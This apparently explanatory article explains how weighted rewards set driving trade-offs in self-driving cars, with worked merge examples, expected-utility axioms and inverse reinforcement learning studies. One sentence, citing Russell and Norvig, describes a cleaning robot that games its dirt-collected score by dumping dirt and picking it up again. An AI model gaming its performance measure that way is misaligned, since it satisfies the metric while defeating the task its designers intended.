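# Robots as reward maximisers: how weighted objectives set the trade-offs in autonomous driving

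## The rational-agent model of a robot and the weighted reward

A rational agent, in artificial intelligence, is a system that chooses the actions with the highest expected value under its objective, given what it knows. Researchers describe many kinds of robot this way, including self-driving cars. The objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of the robot's behaviour. The robot tries to gather as much reward as possible over a whole stretch of behaviour, such as one drive or one lane change. Engineers who work on control and motion planning tend to reverse the sign and use a cost, which the robot should minimise. In economics and philosophy, where much of the theory took shape in the first half of the twentieth century, the usual word for reward is utility.

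Driving is a good test case because its aims often conflict. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list factors that may affect the value of a drive: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and a range of effects on people outside the car. To compare one way of driving with another, a machine has to combine all of these into a single number. The simplest method, and a common one, is to measure each quantity, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. The weights then determine what the car does when, for example, saving time means driving closer to someone else.

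### From states and actions to a policy

The textbook model separates an agent from its environment and divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state. For a car on a motorway, the state would include the position, speed and heading of the car and of those nearby. The agent takes an action, such as turning the steering wheel slightly or touching the brake. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, so the car's own engine and tyres are part of it, as is the wet road. The rule that computes the reward is also part of the environment, because it defines the task.

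Actions have uncertain outcomes. When a car signals and begins to change lanes, the driver in the next lane may make room or speed up. The model assigns a probability to each possible next state and reward, given the present state and the action. The Markov property is the assumption that these probabilities do not depend on anything earlier than the present state. This is mainly a requirement that the state include any relevant history. For example, if it matters that the car behind has flashed its lights for the past ten seconds, the state must include a record of that.

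Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return. In its general form the sum contains a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A task that never ends generally needs a γ below 1, because the sum of rewards could otherwise grow without limit. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A merge or a drive ends, so its designer can leave out the discount. Knox and colleagues note that researchers who train driving systems nearly always discount anyway because it helps learning, although the general view is that the statement of a task with an end should not include a discount.

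A policy maps states to actions. The same policy may produce different trajectories on the same road, since other drivers behave differently from day to day. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. Most algorithms that look for this policy use a recursion in which the value of a state, meaning the expected return from there on, equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent with good estimates of these values can compare actions by their next reward and the value of the states they lead to, without looking far ahead.

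Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard artificial intelligence textbook, defines a rational agent as one that selects, for each sequence of things it might perceive, an action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given that evidence and its built-in knowledge. A rational action can still turn out badly. In their example, a man crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet, but his choice to cross was still rational. The definition also does not require the performance measure to be sensible. If a cleaning robot is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up, it can raise its score by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and picking it up again.

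### Two features and one merge

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) write in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that "(most) robots are rational agents, acting to maximize expected cumulative reward". They add that the objective, whether hard-coded or learned, captures the trade-offs the robot makes between the features that matter for its task. In their example, a self-driving car must change lanes quickly in order to turn right. It brakes suddenly and merges behind another car because it rates speeding up and merging in front as unsafe. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety well ahead of efficiency would expect the braking, but it might frighten a passenger who doesn't.

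A feature, written φ, is a measured quantity that the reward depends on. A weight, written θ, is the number that multiplies it. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

R(s, a, s′) = θ·φ(s, a, s′),

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its own weight and add the products. The weights are the same at every step, so one can total each feature over the whole trajectory ξ first and apply the weights afterwards. The return of the trajectory is then θ·φ(ξ), and the robot's behaviour is

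ξ\* = argmax θ·φ(ξ),

which stands for the trajectory, among all those possible in that environment, with the largest return.

Suppose a car has only two possible trajectories and its reward has only two features. The features are proximity, which rises as the car gets closer to a neighbouring car, and delay, measured in seconds. Merging ahead of the neighbour brings the cars close together but causes no delay, while merging behind leaves more room but delays the car by four seconds.

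| | Proximity | Delay | Return with penalties 4 and 1 | Return with penalties 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0.6 | 0 s | −2.4 | −6 |
| Merge behind | 0.1 | 4 s | −4.4 | −5 |

With a penalty of 4 per unit of proximity and 1 per second of delay, merging ahead has a total penalty of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and merging behind has a total of 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 4 = 4.4, so the car merges ahead. If the proximity penalty rises to 10, the totals become 6 and 5, and the car merges behind, even though its sensors, brakes and knowledge of the road are unchanged. People would call the first car aggressive and the second defensive, but in this model they differ only in the ratio of the proximity penalty to the delay penalty.

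Merging ahead adds 0.5 of proximity and saves 4 seconds, so the two options tie when 0.5 times the proximity penalty equals 4 times the delay penalty. This happens when the proximity penalty is 8 times the delay penalty. The car merges ahead if the ratio is lower than 8 and behind if it is higher.

The figure of 8 applies only to this gap in the traffic. If merging ahead saved only one second for the same extra 0.5 of proximity, the switch would come at a ratio of 2, and the car with penalties 4 and 1 would merge behind. So an aggressive car may still brake and wait in many situations. In other situations, the weights make no difference. Huang and colleagues point out that with no other cars nearby, a car will keep its lane and drive at the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance.

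They also remark that writing the reward as a weighted sum loses no generality, since a feature can be as complicated as one likes. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because any reward becomes a weighted sum if one treats the entire formula as a single feature with a weight of 1. The weighted sum constrains the designer only when the features are quantities that could be measured separately, like closeness and time. It then implies that a given amount of one always makes up for a fixed amount of another.

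### A small chance of a crash

The example so far treats the outcome of each action as known, and so does the argmax formula. Huang and colleagues include the other cars' trajectories in the description of the environment, so there is no need to average over possible outcomes. In a real merge, those trajectories are less certain.

With the earlier penalties of 4 and 1, the car merges ahead. If doing so also carries a 1% chance of a crash, and a crash adds a penalty of C to those for proximity and delay, the expected return of merging ahead becomes −2.4 − 0.01C, while that of merging behind stays at −4.4. The two are equal when C is 200, so the car still merges ahead when C is 100, for an expected return of −3.4, but merges behind when C is 1,000, because merging ahead would then return −12.4.

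For this merge, if the crash penalty is C, the highest crash probability the car will accept is 2/C. With a penalty of 200, it accepts a risk of up to one crash in a hundred merges. With a penalty of 20,000 the limit is one in ten thousand, and with two million it is one in a million. A designer who sets the crash penalty therefore also sets an acceptable crash rate, whether or not she thinks of it that way.

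Uncertainty also gives the car a reason to gather information. With C still at 1,000, a third option could be to hold back for one second, which lowers the return by 1, and see for certain whether the neighbour is about to act in the way that would cause the crash. In 99 cases out of 100 the car then merges ahead safely, for a total of −3.4. In the remaining case it merges behind, for a total of −5.4. The expected return is −3.42, which is better than merging behind at once. *Intelligent Agents* treats such information gathering as an important part of rationality and gives the example of looking before crossing a road. The benefit of looking comes from the crash penalty and the probabilities, not from any feature in the reward for caution or curiosity. Using this option requires a policy rather than a single trajectory fixed in advance, because the car's action must depend on whether the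 neighbour yields.

### Scale, units and the discount factor

Multiplying every weight in the example by three raises the penalties to 12 and 3. Merging ahead then scores −7.2 and merging behind scores −13.2, and the crash penalty at which the choice changes rises from 200 to 600. The car behaves exactly as before, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every expected return by that number and keeps their order. Whether a proximity penalty of 12 is stricter than one of 4 therefore depends on the other weights.

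Adding a constant to the reward, however, can change the car's choice. Suppose the car receives a bonus of 1 for each second it spends on the manoeuvre. Merging behind takes four seconds longer, so it earns four more points, which cancel the penalty for delay. Ignoring the bonus for the time both manoeuvres share, merging behind scores −0.4 against −2.4 for the alternative, so the car now merges behind. A constant bonus per step leaves the comparison unchanged only when all the trajectories have the same length.

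The effect of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. If the designer measures the delay in minutes but keeps the penalty at 1, the four seconds of merging behind reduce the reward by about 0.07 instead of 4. The car then merges behind, because the reward for doing so is −0.47, compared with −2.4 for merging ahead. To preserve the old behaviour, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 60 per minute. This mistake is easy to spot, but a similar one is harder to notice when a feature adds up readings over time. Suppose the proximity figures of 0.6 and 0.1 are sums over the steps of a simulation, and an engineer doubles the number of steps per second. The sums double to 1.2 and 0.2, while the delay in seconds stays the same. With penalties of 4 on proximity and 1 on delay, both options now have a reward of −4.8, so the car is indifferent between them even though the engineer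 changed only a technical setting that people don't usually think of as part of the objective.

The reward that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments shows how little a weight conveys by itself. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane highway with one other car, and its reward has five features. The first measures closeness to the other car with a bell-shaped curve, which is high when the cars are near each other and almost zero when they are well apart. The rest are squared acceleration, squared deviation from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights, in the same order, are −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5. Huang and colleagues describe this reward as not overly cautious about keeping away from other cars, although someone who saw only the −64 would expect an extremely timid car.

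They set the discount factor to 1. Any other value would have acted as one more weight. Suppose that in the merge the proximity penalty falls entirely in the first second, and merging behind adds a delay penalty of 1 in each of four seconds. Without discounting, the delay penalty totals 4. If each second counts half as much as the one before, it totals 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, so merging behind scores −2.275 and merging ahead scores −2.4. The car switches from merging ahead to merging behind, with the penalties still at 4 and 1, because later delay now counts for less.

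### Planners, policies and the origin of the weights

Both a planner and a trained policy can fit this description. A planner is a program that searches for the best trajectory under an explicit reward while the robot is running. In the example, it would compute −2.4 and −4.4 and send the first manoeuvre to the wheels. A trained policy, often a neural network, maps the situation directly to an action. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, usually in simulation, and is adjusted to obtain a higher return. The finished network need not store the reward weights of 4 and 1, because they were used during training to calculate the return.

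A planner is easier to adjust than an ordinary trained policy when someone wants the car to behave differently. If the planner's proximity penalty is raised from 4 to 10, the car merges behind at the next opportunity, whereas a trained policy carries on as before until someone retrains it. *Intelligent Agents* draws a similar contrast between a reflex agent, which brakes when it sees brake lights, and an agent that works out that the car in front will slow down and that it must brake to avoid hitting it. When it starts to rain, the second agent only has to update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes as a result. Many of the reflex agent's rules have to be rewritten. Russell and Norvig note that a reflex agent can still be rational, because they define rationality by behaviour, which different mechanisms can produce. One of their simplest programs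 for a cleaning robot does as well as any program could under the conditions they specify, yet it contains no representation of what it is maximising.

Neither machine reaches the ideal in practice. A planner has a fraction of a second to search an enormous set of trajectories and may miss the best one. A policy may choose badly in a situation that was rare in training. *Intelligent Agents* notes that perfect rationality usually takes too much computation to achieve. This makes a car's behaviour harder to explain, because bad driving can result from a bad objective or from failure to pursue a good one. If a car with penalties of 4 and 1 merges behind in the situation of the table, for example, the fault must lie in the search, the training or the car's perception of the road, rather than in its weights.

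In a hard-coded objective, a designer sets the features and weights. In a learned objective, an algorithm estimates them from human behaviour or judgements, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. If a driver is a reward maximiser with the two features in the table, merging ahead in that situation shows only that her ratio of proximity penalty to delay penalty is below 8. A planner can use either hard-coded or learned weights, and engineers can train a policy on either. Some policies instead imitate recorded human driving without using a reward, so they are reward maximisers only in the sense that they may act as if they had one.

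*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) includes a construction that makes almost any machine a reward maximiser. Given a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the reward is +1 for that action and −1 for every other action. The policy maximises this reward, and the same construction works for a policy that steers into a ditch. Saying that a car maximises some reward therefore tells us almost nothing about it. The claim is informative when the reward comes from something other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, such as a file the engineers wrote beforehand, or when a few weights that fit the car's behaviour in some situations also predict its behaviour in others. The claim is informative for the model of Huang and colleagues, because one set of five weights determines what their simulated car does in all 21,216 highway situations they considered.

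### Why the expected value

The model tells the car to average over outcomes. It could have told it to avoid the worst case, or to ignore any outcome less likely than one in a thousand. The usual defence of the average goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences and asked when such preferences amount to maximising an expected value. Their objects of choice are lotteries, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Merging ahead, with its 1% chance of a crash, is a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms:

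- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some probability p at which a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes both with the same third option in the same proportion.

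The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the options as the agent does. This function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will trade A for B, B for C, and C plus a little money for A can end up with A again but less money. Continuity meets more resistance, because it implies that even the worst outcome is worth risking for a small gain if its probability is low enough. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, could be worth ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. In the merge, continuity means that the break-even probability 2/C exists, and Knox and colleagues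 use the axiom in this way to work out how much crash risk a given driving reward allows. A car for which any chance of a crash outweighed any benefit would violate continuity, and it would never drive, since every drive carries some chance of a crash.

Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In one version of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people choose the $2,500 lottery. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires people to prefer the $2,400 option in both pairs or in neither, and no utility function can produce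 both popular choices. Philosophers disagree about whether these choices are irrational or the axiom is mistaken. They also disagree about completeness, and many hold that rationality does not require anyone to have a view on, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.

A machine that computes an expected number for each option and picks the highest satisfies the four axioms automatically. The axioms matter more for the people whose wishes the number is meant to represent. If those people have gaps in their preferences, or choose as Allais's subjects do, no weights will reproduce their preferences exactly, but an algorithm that estimates weights from their behaviour will still return some. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* gives a similar warning to users of inverse reinforcement learning.

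Expected utility also differs from the sum of rewards that robots actually maximise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility can apply to a whole history, which might be good or bad in ways that do not divide into steps. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examined a conjecture by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that one can think of any goal as maximising expected summed reward. They proved that this holds exactly when preferences over histories satisfy a fifth axiom as well as the other four, and they wrote out the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

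A passenger has equal chances of a pleasant ride and a rough one, and one of the two will start with an added hard brake. With no discounting, the fifth axiom requires her not to care which. She will care if the rough ride already has hard brakes in it and she finds the third hard brake of a journey much worse than the first. A fixed penalty per brake cannot represent that preference, but the designer can include the number of earlier brakes in the state so that the penalty can depend on it. The theorem also explains the trouble with the bonus per second. Its reward is unique only up to a positive scale factor, so a constant cannot be freely added to it, as it can to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility.

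*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting all five axioms means accepting that any two goals are comparable and commensurable, meaning that they share a common scale. For a car, this implies that some number of seconds saved is worth some probability of injuring a pedestrian. Designers who refuse to name such a rate can rank their rules in strict order of priority instead of using a weighted sum, but this typically means giving up the continuity axiom.

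## Rewards learned from three human driving styles

Few drivers could say how many seconds they would give up to stay another metre away from the next car. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that although they were competent drivers, they could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. In their experience, engineers often adjust a hand-written reward until the robot behaves as they want. The alternative is to record people driving and work out which reward would explain their driving. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, did this for an aggressive driver, an evasive driver and a tailgater, and computed how a simulated car would drive under each reward.

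### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, which control engineers call inverse optimal control, is the search for a reward that explains recorded behaviour. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal.

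Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward from which a machine could learn to behave well. They also expected a reward to be a shorter description of behaviour than a policy. A policy for motorway driving has to cover every arrangement of traffic, whereas a reward might need only a few weights.

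Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every way of driving equally good. They suggested choosing a reward that scores the observed behaviour as far above the alternatives as possible.

Abbeel and Ng based a driving experiment on this idea. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the human driver beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the driver more than a small advantage. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car, faster than all the others on the highway, for two minutes in each of five styles. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The learned weight on collisions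 was −0.0767 for the style that put avoiding collisions first and +0.2340 for the style that consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. In the second of these styles, the learned policy was in collision 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the human.

They guaranteed that if the learned policy has the same average total of every feature as the driver, its return equals the driver's under any set of weights. This includes the driver's true weights, which they did not claim to have found. A car can therefore copy a driver successfully with the wrong reward, at least on the roads where it learned.

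### A driver who makes mistakes

A person who merges twice in the same traffic will not do exactly the same thing both times, so no reward makes both merges the single best trajectory. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving every trajectory a probability. Many probability distributions have the same average feature totals as the recorded driving. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those totals. In this distribution the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return:

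P(u) = exp(R(u)) / Z.

Here u is the list of actions along the trajectory, R(u) is the trajectory's return, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier merge, with penalties of 4 on proximity and 1 on delay, merging ahead had a return of −2.4 and merging behind −4.4. The difference of 2 makes merging ahead e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as merging behind, so this driver merges ahead 88% of the time. With penalties of 10 and 1, she merges behind 73% of the time. Tripling the first pair to 12 and 3 raises the probability of merging ahead to 99.8%. Tripling the weights did not change a perfect maximiser's choice, but in this model it describes a more consistent driver.

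An algorithm then looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best-fitting weights make the model's expected total for each feature equal the recorded total, the condition Abbeel and Ng had used. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used in the fitting, the model's most probable route matched 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected time.

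Z is easy to compute for two ways of merging, and for a road map it can be computed with a recursion over the road segments. The car in Levine and Koltun's simulator has continuous controls for the accelerator, brakes and steering, and its state includes position, orientation, and linear and angular velocity. Using the same recursion would require dividing these quantities into a grid. If six numbers describe the state and each can take 100 values, the grid has a trillion cells, and the algorithm has to repeat the calculation each time it tries new weights. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

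### Looking only near the demonstration

Levine and Koltun avoided this by looking at the return only in the neighbourhood of what the driver did. If δ is a small change to her actions, a second-order expansion gives

R(u + δ) ≈ R(u) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

The gradient g lists how fast the return would change with each action. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the return curves. Putting this into Z gives

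Z ≈ exp(R(u)) ∫ exp(gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ) dδ.

Completing the square turns the exponent into

½(δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

The first part is now a bell curve, provided the return curves downwards in every direction, and its integral has a known value of (2π)^(d/2) |−H|^(−½), where d is the number of action values in the trajectory. The second part does not depend on δ. On dividing exp(R(u)) by Z, the return of the demonstration cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is

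log P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

This is the Laplace approximation. (Levine and Koltun's final formula prints |H| in the second term. The step before it has |−H|, which the logarithm needs when d is odd.)

The first term is zero when the gradient is zero and negative otherwise, so it penalises any reward under which the driver could have done better by slightly changing her speed or steering. The second term favours rewards under which a slight change would have greatly reduced her return. It also rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, because a flat return has no curvature and the logarithm goes to minus infinity. The third term is the same for every reward.

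No other trajectory appears in the formula, so the driver's trajectory need not be the best overall, only one that small changes would not have improved much. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. They tested this on a simpler task, in which an agent crosses a plane with one region of high reward and four of low reward. Both versions of their method learned the right behaviour from examples that were only locally optimal, while the earlier maximum-entropy method did not, however many examples it received.

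They acknowledge that when a driver really has compared the alternatives, the local method discards the information in her choice. For example, the limit of 8 on the ratio of penalties in the merge came from comparing two separate manoeuvres, but the local method uses only how the driver carried out the one she chose.

The features must also vary smoothly, because the formula uses their derivatives. This rules out a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 on impact, although it would be a natural way to represent a crash. If the demonstration lies in a valley of the return under some trial weights, the logarithm of |−H| may be undefined. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun start with an extra feature that bends the return downwards everywhere and gradually reduce its weight to zero.

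### Two speeds and two weights

A case with a single action shows what the formula does. Suppose a driver chooses a speed v, in metres per second, and her reward is

r(v) = −a(v − 30)² − b(v − 20)².

The first term could stand for her wish to arrive soon, and the second for keeping pace with slow traffic nearby. She drives at 26 on one occasion and at 28 on another. The gradient is −2a(v − 30) − 2b(v − 20), and the Hessian is −2(a + b). Writing s for a + b and m for (30a + 20b)/s, the speed with the highest reward, the approximate log likelihood of one demonstration is

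−s(v − m)² + ½log(2s) − ½log 2π.

The best value of m is the average of the two speeds, 27. Both demonstrations are then 1 away from m, so the total for the pair is −2s + log(2s) − log 2π, which is highest at s = 0.5. Since 27 is seven tenths of the way from 20 to 30, a is seven tenths of s, or 0.35, and b is the remaining 0.15.

The ratio of the two weights sets the preferred speed, and their total sets how consistent the driver is taken to be. If she had driven at 22 and 32, the preferred speed would still be 27, but the weights would fall to 0.014 and 0.006. A planner would drive at 27 with either pair. With a single demonstration at 27 there is no best fit at all, because the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow. (The reward here is quadratic, so the approximation is exact. For a real drive it is not.)

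### The aggressive driver, the evasive driver and the tailgater

For the driving experiment, Levine and Koltun used sixteen 13-second examples of people driving in their simulator. The aggressive driver cuts off other cars, the evasive one drives fast but leaves plenty of room, and the tailgater follows closely. The features were speed, deviation from the centre of the lane, and bell-shaped measures of closeness to the front, back and sides of the other cars.

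The learned reward was a Gaussian process, a flexible function fitted through a set of points, rather than a weighted sum of these features. The algorithm learned a reward value for combinations of feature readings that occurred in the demonstrations, and it estimated the reward of any other combination from its similarity to those. Each feature still has a number, but it sets how much a difference in that feature counts when the algorithm judges similarity. Speed therefore doesn't make up for closeness at a fixed rate, and being just behind another car could have a high reward at 100 kph and a low one at 160. This flexibility let the researchers use simple features, but the function generally takes more examples to fit, and nobody can read the driver's trade-offs from a short list of weights.

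Levine and Koltun tested the learned rewards by comparing paths generated from them with human drives that began in the same situations and were not used in the fitting, because there was no true reward to check them against. "Close" in the table means within two car lengths.

| Style | Path | Average speed | Time close behind a car | Time close in front of a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 kph | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
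| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 kph | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 kph | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 kph | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 kph | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 kph | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The styles are easy to tell apart, and the learned average speeds for the aggressive and evasive styles are within 1 kph of the human ones. Levine and Koltun describe the learned and human statistics as similar. That is fair for the aggressive style, although the learned car spends a quarter less time just in front of others. The learned evasive car spends 10.9 seconds close to other cars, against 7.3 for the human, which is a noticeable difference for a style defined by keeping clear. The match is worst for the tailgater, where the learned car is 17.8 kph slower than the human and never gets in front of anyone. One possible reason is that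 a planner with a high reward for following will stay behind a car, while a person sometimes overtakes.

The measures are also close to the features used for learning, and matching averages do not show that the car made the same moves as the driver at the same moments. Still, the rewards roughly predicted how each person would drive in situations not used in the fitting, so describing these drivers as reward maximisers has some predictive value.

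### Fitting rewards to real traffic

Sun and colleagues applied the same local likelihood to recordings of cars joining Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They fitted one reward to merging ahead and another to merging behind, because a driver who has decided to go behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. Each reward was a plain weighted sum of features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other cars and how much the merge disadvantages the driver already in the lane. A second model compares the two manoeuvres, which the local method does not do, and predicts which one the driver will choose.

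In a test on 20 trajectories, the predicted paths were on average 0.62 metres from the real ones over three seconds. At predicting the drivers' decisions, the method had a better overall score than a neural network and a hidden Markov model (an older statistical method), because it gave less probability to aggressive or dangerous moves that did not happen. But it was worse than both at giving a high probability to what the driver actually did.

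*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested Levine and Koltun's method directly on recordings of real traffic at roundabouts, using weighted sums. It compared the method with three alternatives, including Wu and colleagues' own, which estimates Z from a set of plausible sample trajectories. When cars drove freely, the average error was 0.23 metres for Levine and Koltun's method and 0.21 for Wu and colleagues'. When one car had to merge with another, the errors were 0.14 and 0.066 metres. Levine and Koltun's method took 60 to 90 minutes to fit, while the newer one took about 5. The older method was also sensitive to noise in the recordings and to the choice of features. Wu and colleagues had an interest in the result, but one would expect these weaknesses from a formula that depends on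 second derivatives at the exact points where a person happened to drive. A method that learned its own features with neural networks did much worse, with an error of 3.73 metres in free driving and 46.70 on unfamiliar roads, which they suspected was because it had too little data.

In the merging case, Wu and colleagues learned a weight of 1 for longitudinal acceleration (speeding up and braking) and weights of 0.022 and 0.007 for the two measures of closeness to the other car, after rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. They concluded that people care more about acceleration. But the sample trajectories in Z were all free of collisions, because the researchers had built safety into the sampling. The weights therefore describe how drivers choose among safe trajectories, and they would be a poor guide for a planner that also considered unsafe ones.

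The same study fitted one reward to all the drivers, so that reward is an average across them. More recent studies try to distinguish between drivers. *HAD-Gen* (2025) groups recorded vehicles by driving style and fits a maximum-entropy reward to each group, to create varied traffic for simulations. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates a single angle for each driver, which represents how she balances her own interests against those of others. It updates a probability distribution over this angle as the car moves, to predict what she will do next.

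Other researchers use an adversarial method, which *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) applies to demonstrations from real traffic. One network learns to distinguish recorded driving from generated driving, and its score serves as the reward for a policy that learns to generate driving the network classifies as recorded. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists these rewards among the method's advantages because they can capture different driving styles without being written by hand.

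### Many rewards for one way of driving

The main objection to reading preferences from such rewards, raised by Ng and Russell, is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Excluding the all-zero reward does not solve this problem. Suppose someone adds 5 points to the reward each time the car moves in close behind a lorry and subtracts 5 each time it leaves that position. On a drive that starts and ends away from any lorry, these changes cancel, so every trajectory keeps its old return. The driver behaves as before, but the reward now appears to favour tailgating lorries.

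Theorists call such a change potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, in the maximum-entropy model, unlimited data on behaviour would determine the reward except for potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, as in a real car, and adds that the reward is also undetermined for events with zero probability.

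Levine and Koltun's features describe the car's situation at one moment and do not record whether it is arriving behind a lorry or leaving, so they largely exclude this ambiguity. But choosing features does not remove every ambiguity. In the speed example, suppose there is a third term, −c(v − 25)², for a speed limit of 25. The weights a = 0.35, b = 0.15 and c = 0 fit the two demonstrations as well as a = 0.2, b = 0 and c = 0.3, because both sets give a preferred speed of 27 and add up to 0.5. When the slow traffic clears, the term for 20 disappears. A car using the first reward then speeds up to 30, while a car using the second stays at 27.

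Crash penalties are hard to learn for a related reason. In the earlier merge with a 1% chance of a crash, a perfect maximiser would go behind whether the crash penalty was 1,000 or a million, so we can't tell from that choice which penalty the driver has, even though the two correspond to very different attitudes to risk.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee means that the ambiguity does little harm when the aim is to copy a driver under the same conditions. Adopting a convention, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero, produces a single answer, but the convention is not evidence about the driver. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy and chooses among them by assuming a simple structure, such as a reward with few non-zero entries. That assumption can be reasonable, but it would not settle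 the speed example, because each reward there has two non-zero weights.

A better remedy is to observe the same driver under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity as long as the reward stays the same. In the speed example, one recording made after the slow traffic has gone would be enough to distinguish 30 from 27. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports a 2022 proof that, if actions have different enough effects across the environments, a learned reward will transfer to a new one even when the demonstrations do not fully determine it. Traffic recordings from a single roundabout or ramp do not provide that variety.

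### Errors in the model of the driver

All these results assume that the researchers know how a driver's behaviour depends on her reward. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate why this matters with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model, which treats each turning as a separate noisy choice, gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others. If drivers use the three routes equally, a researcher using the rival model would infer that the shared road leads to something better, by about 0.7 units of reward, even though the drivers have no such preference.

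Small errors of this kind can change the weights a lot. Suppose the speedometer of the driver who went at 26 and 28 reads 2 too high. She believed she was driving at 28 and 30, so her preferred speed is 29 and the correct weights are 0.45 and 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The ratio between them is 9, but a researcher who did not know about the speedometer error would have estimated it at about 2.3.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors, because a full account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore focuses on how inaccurate the model can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong.

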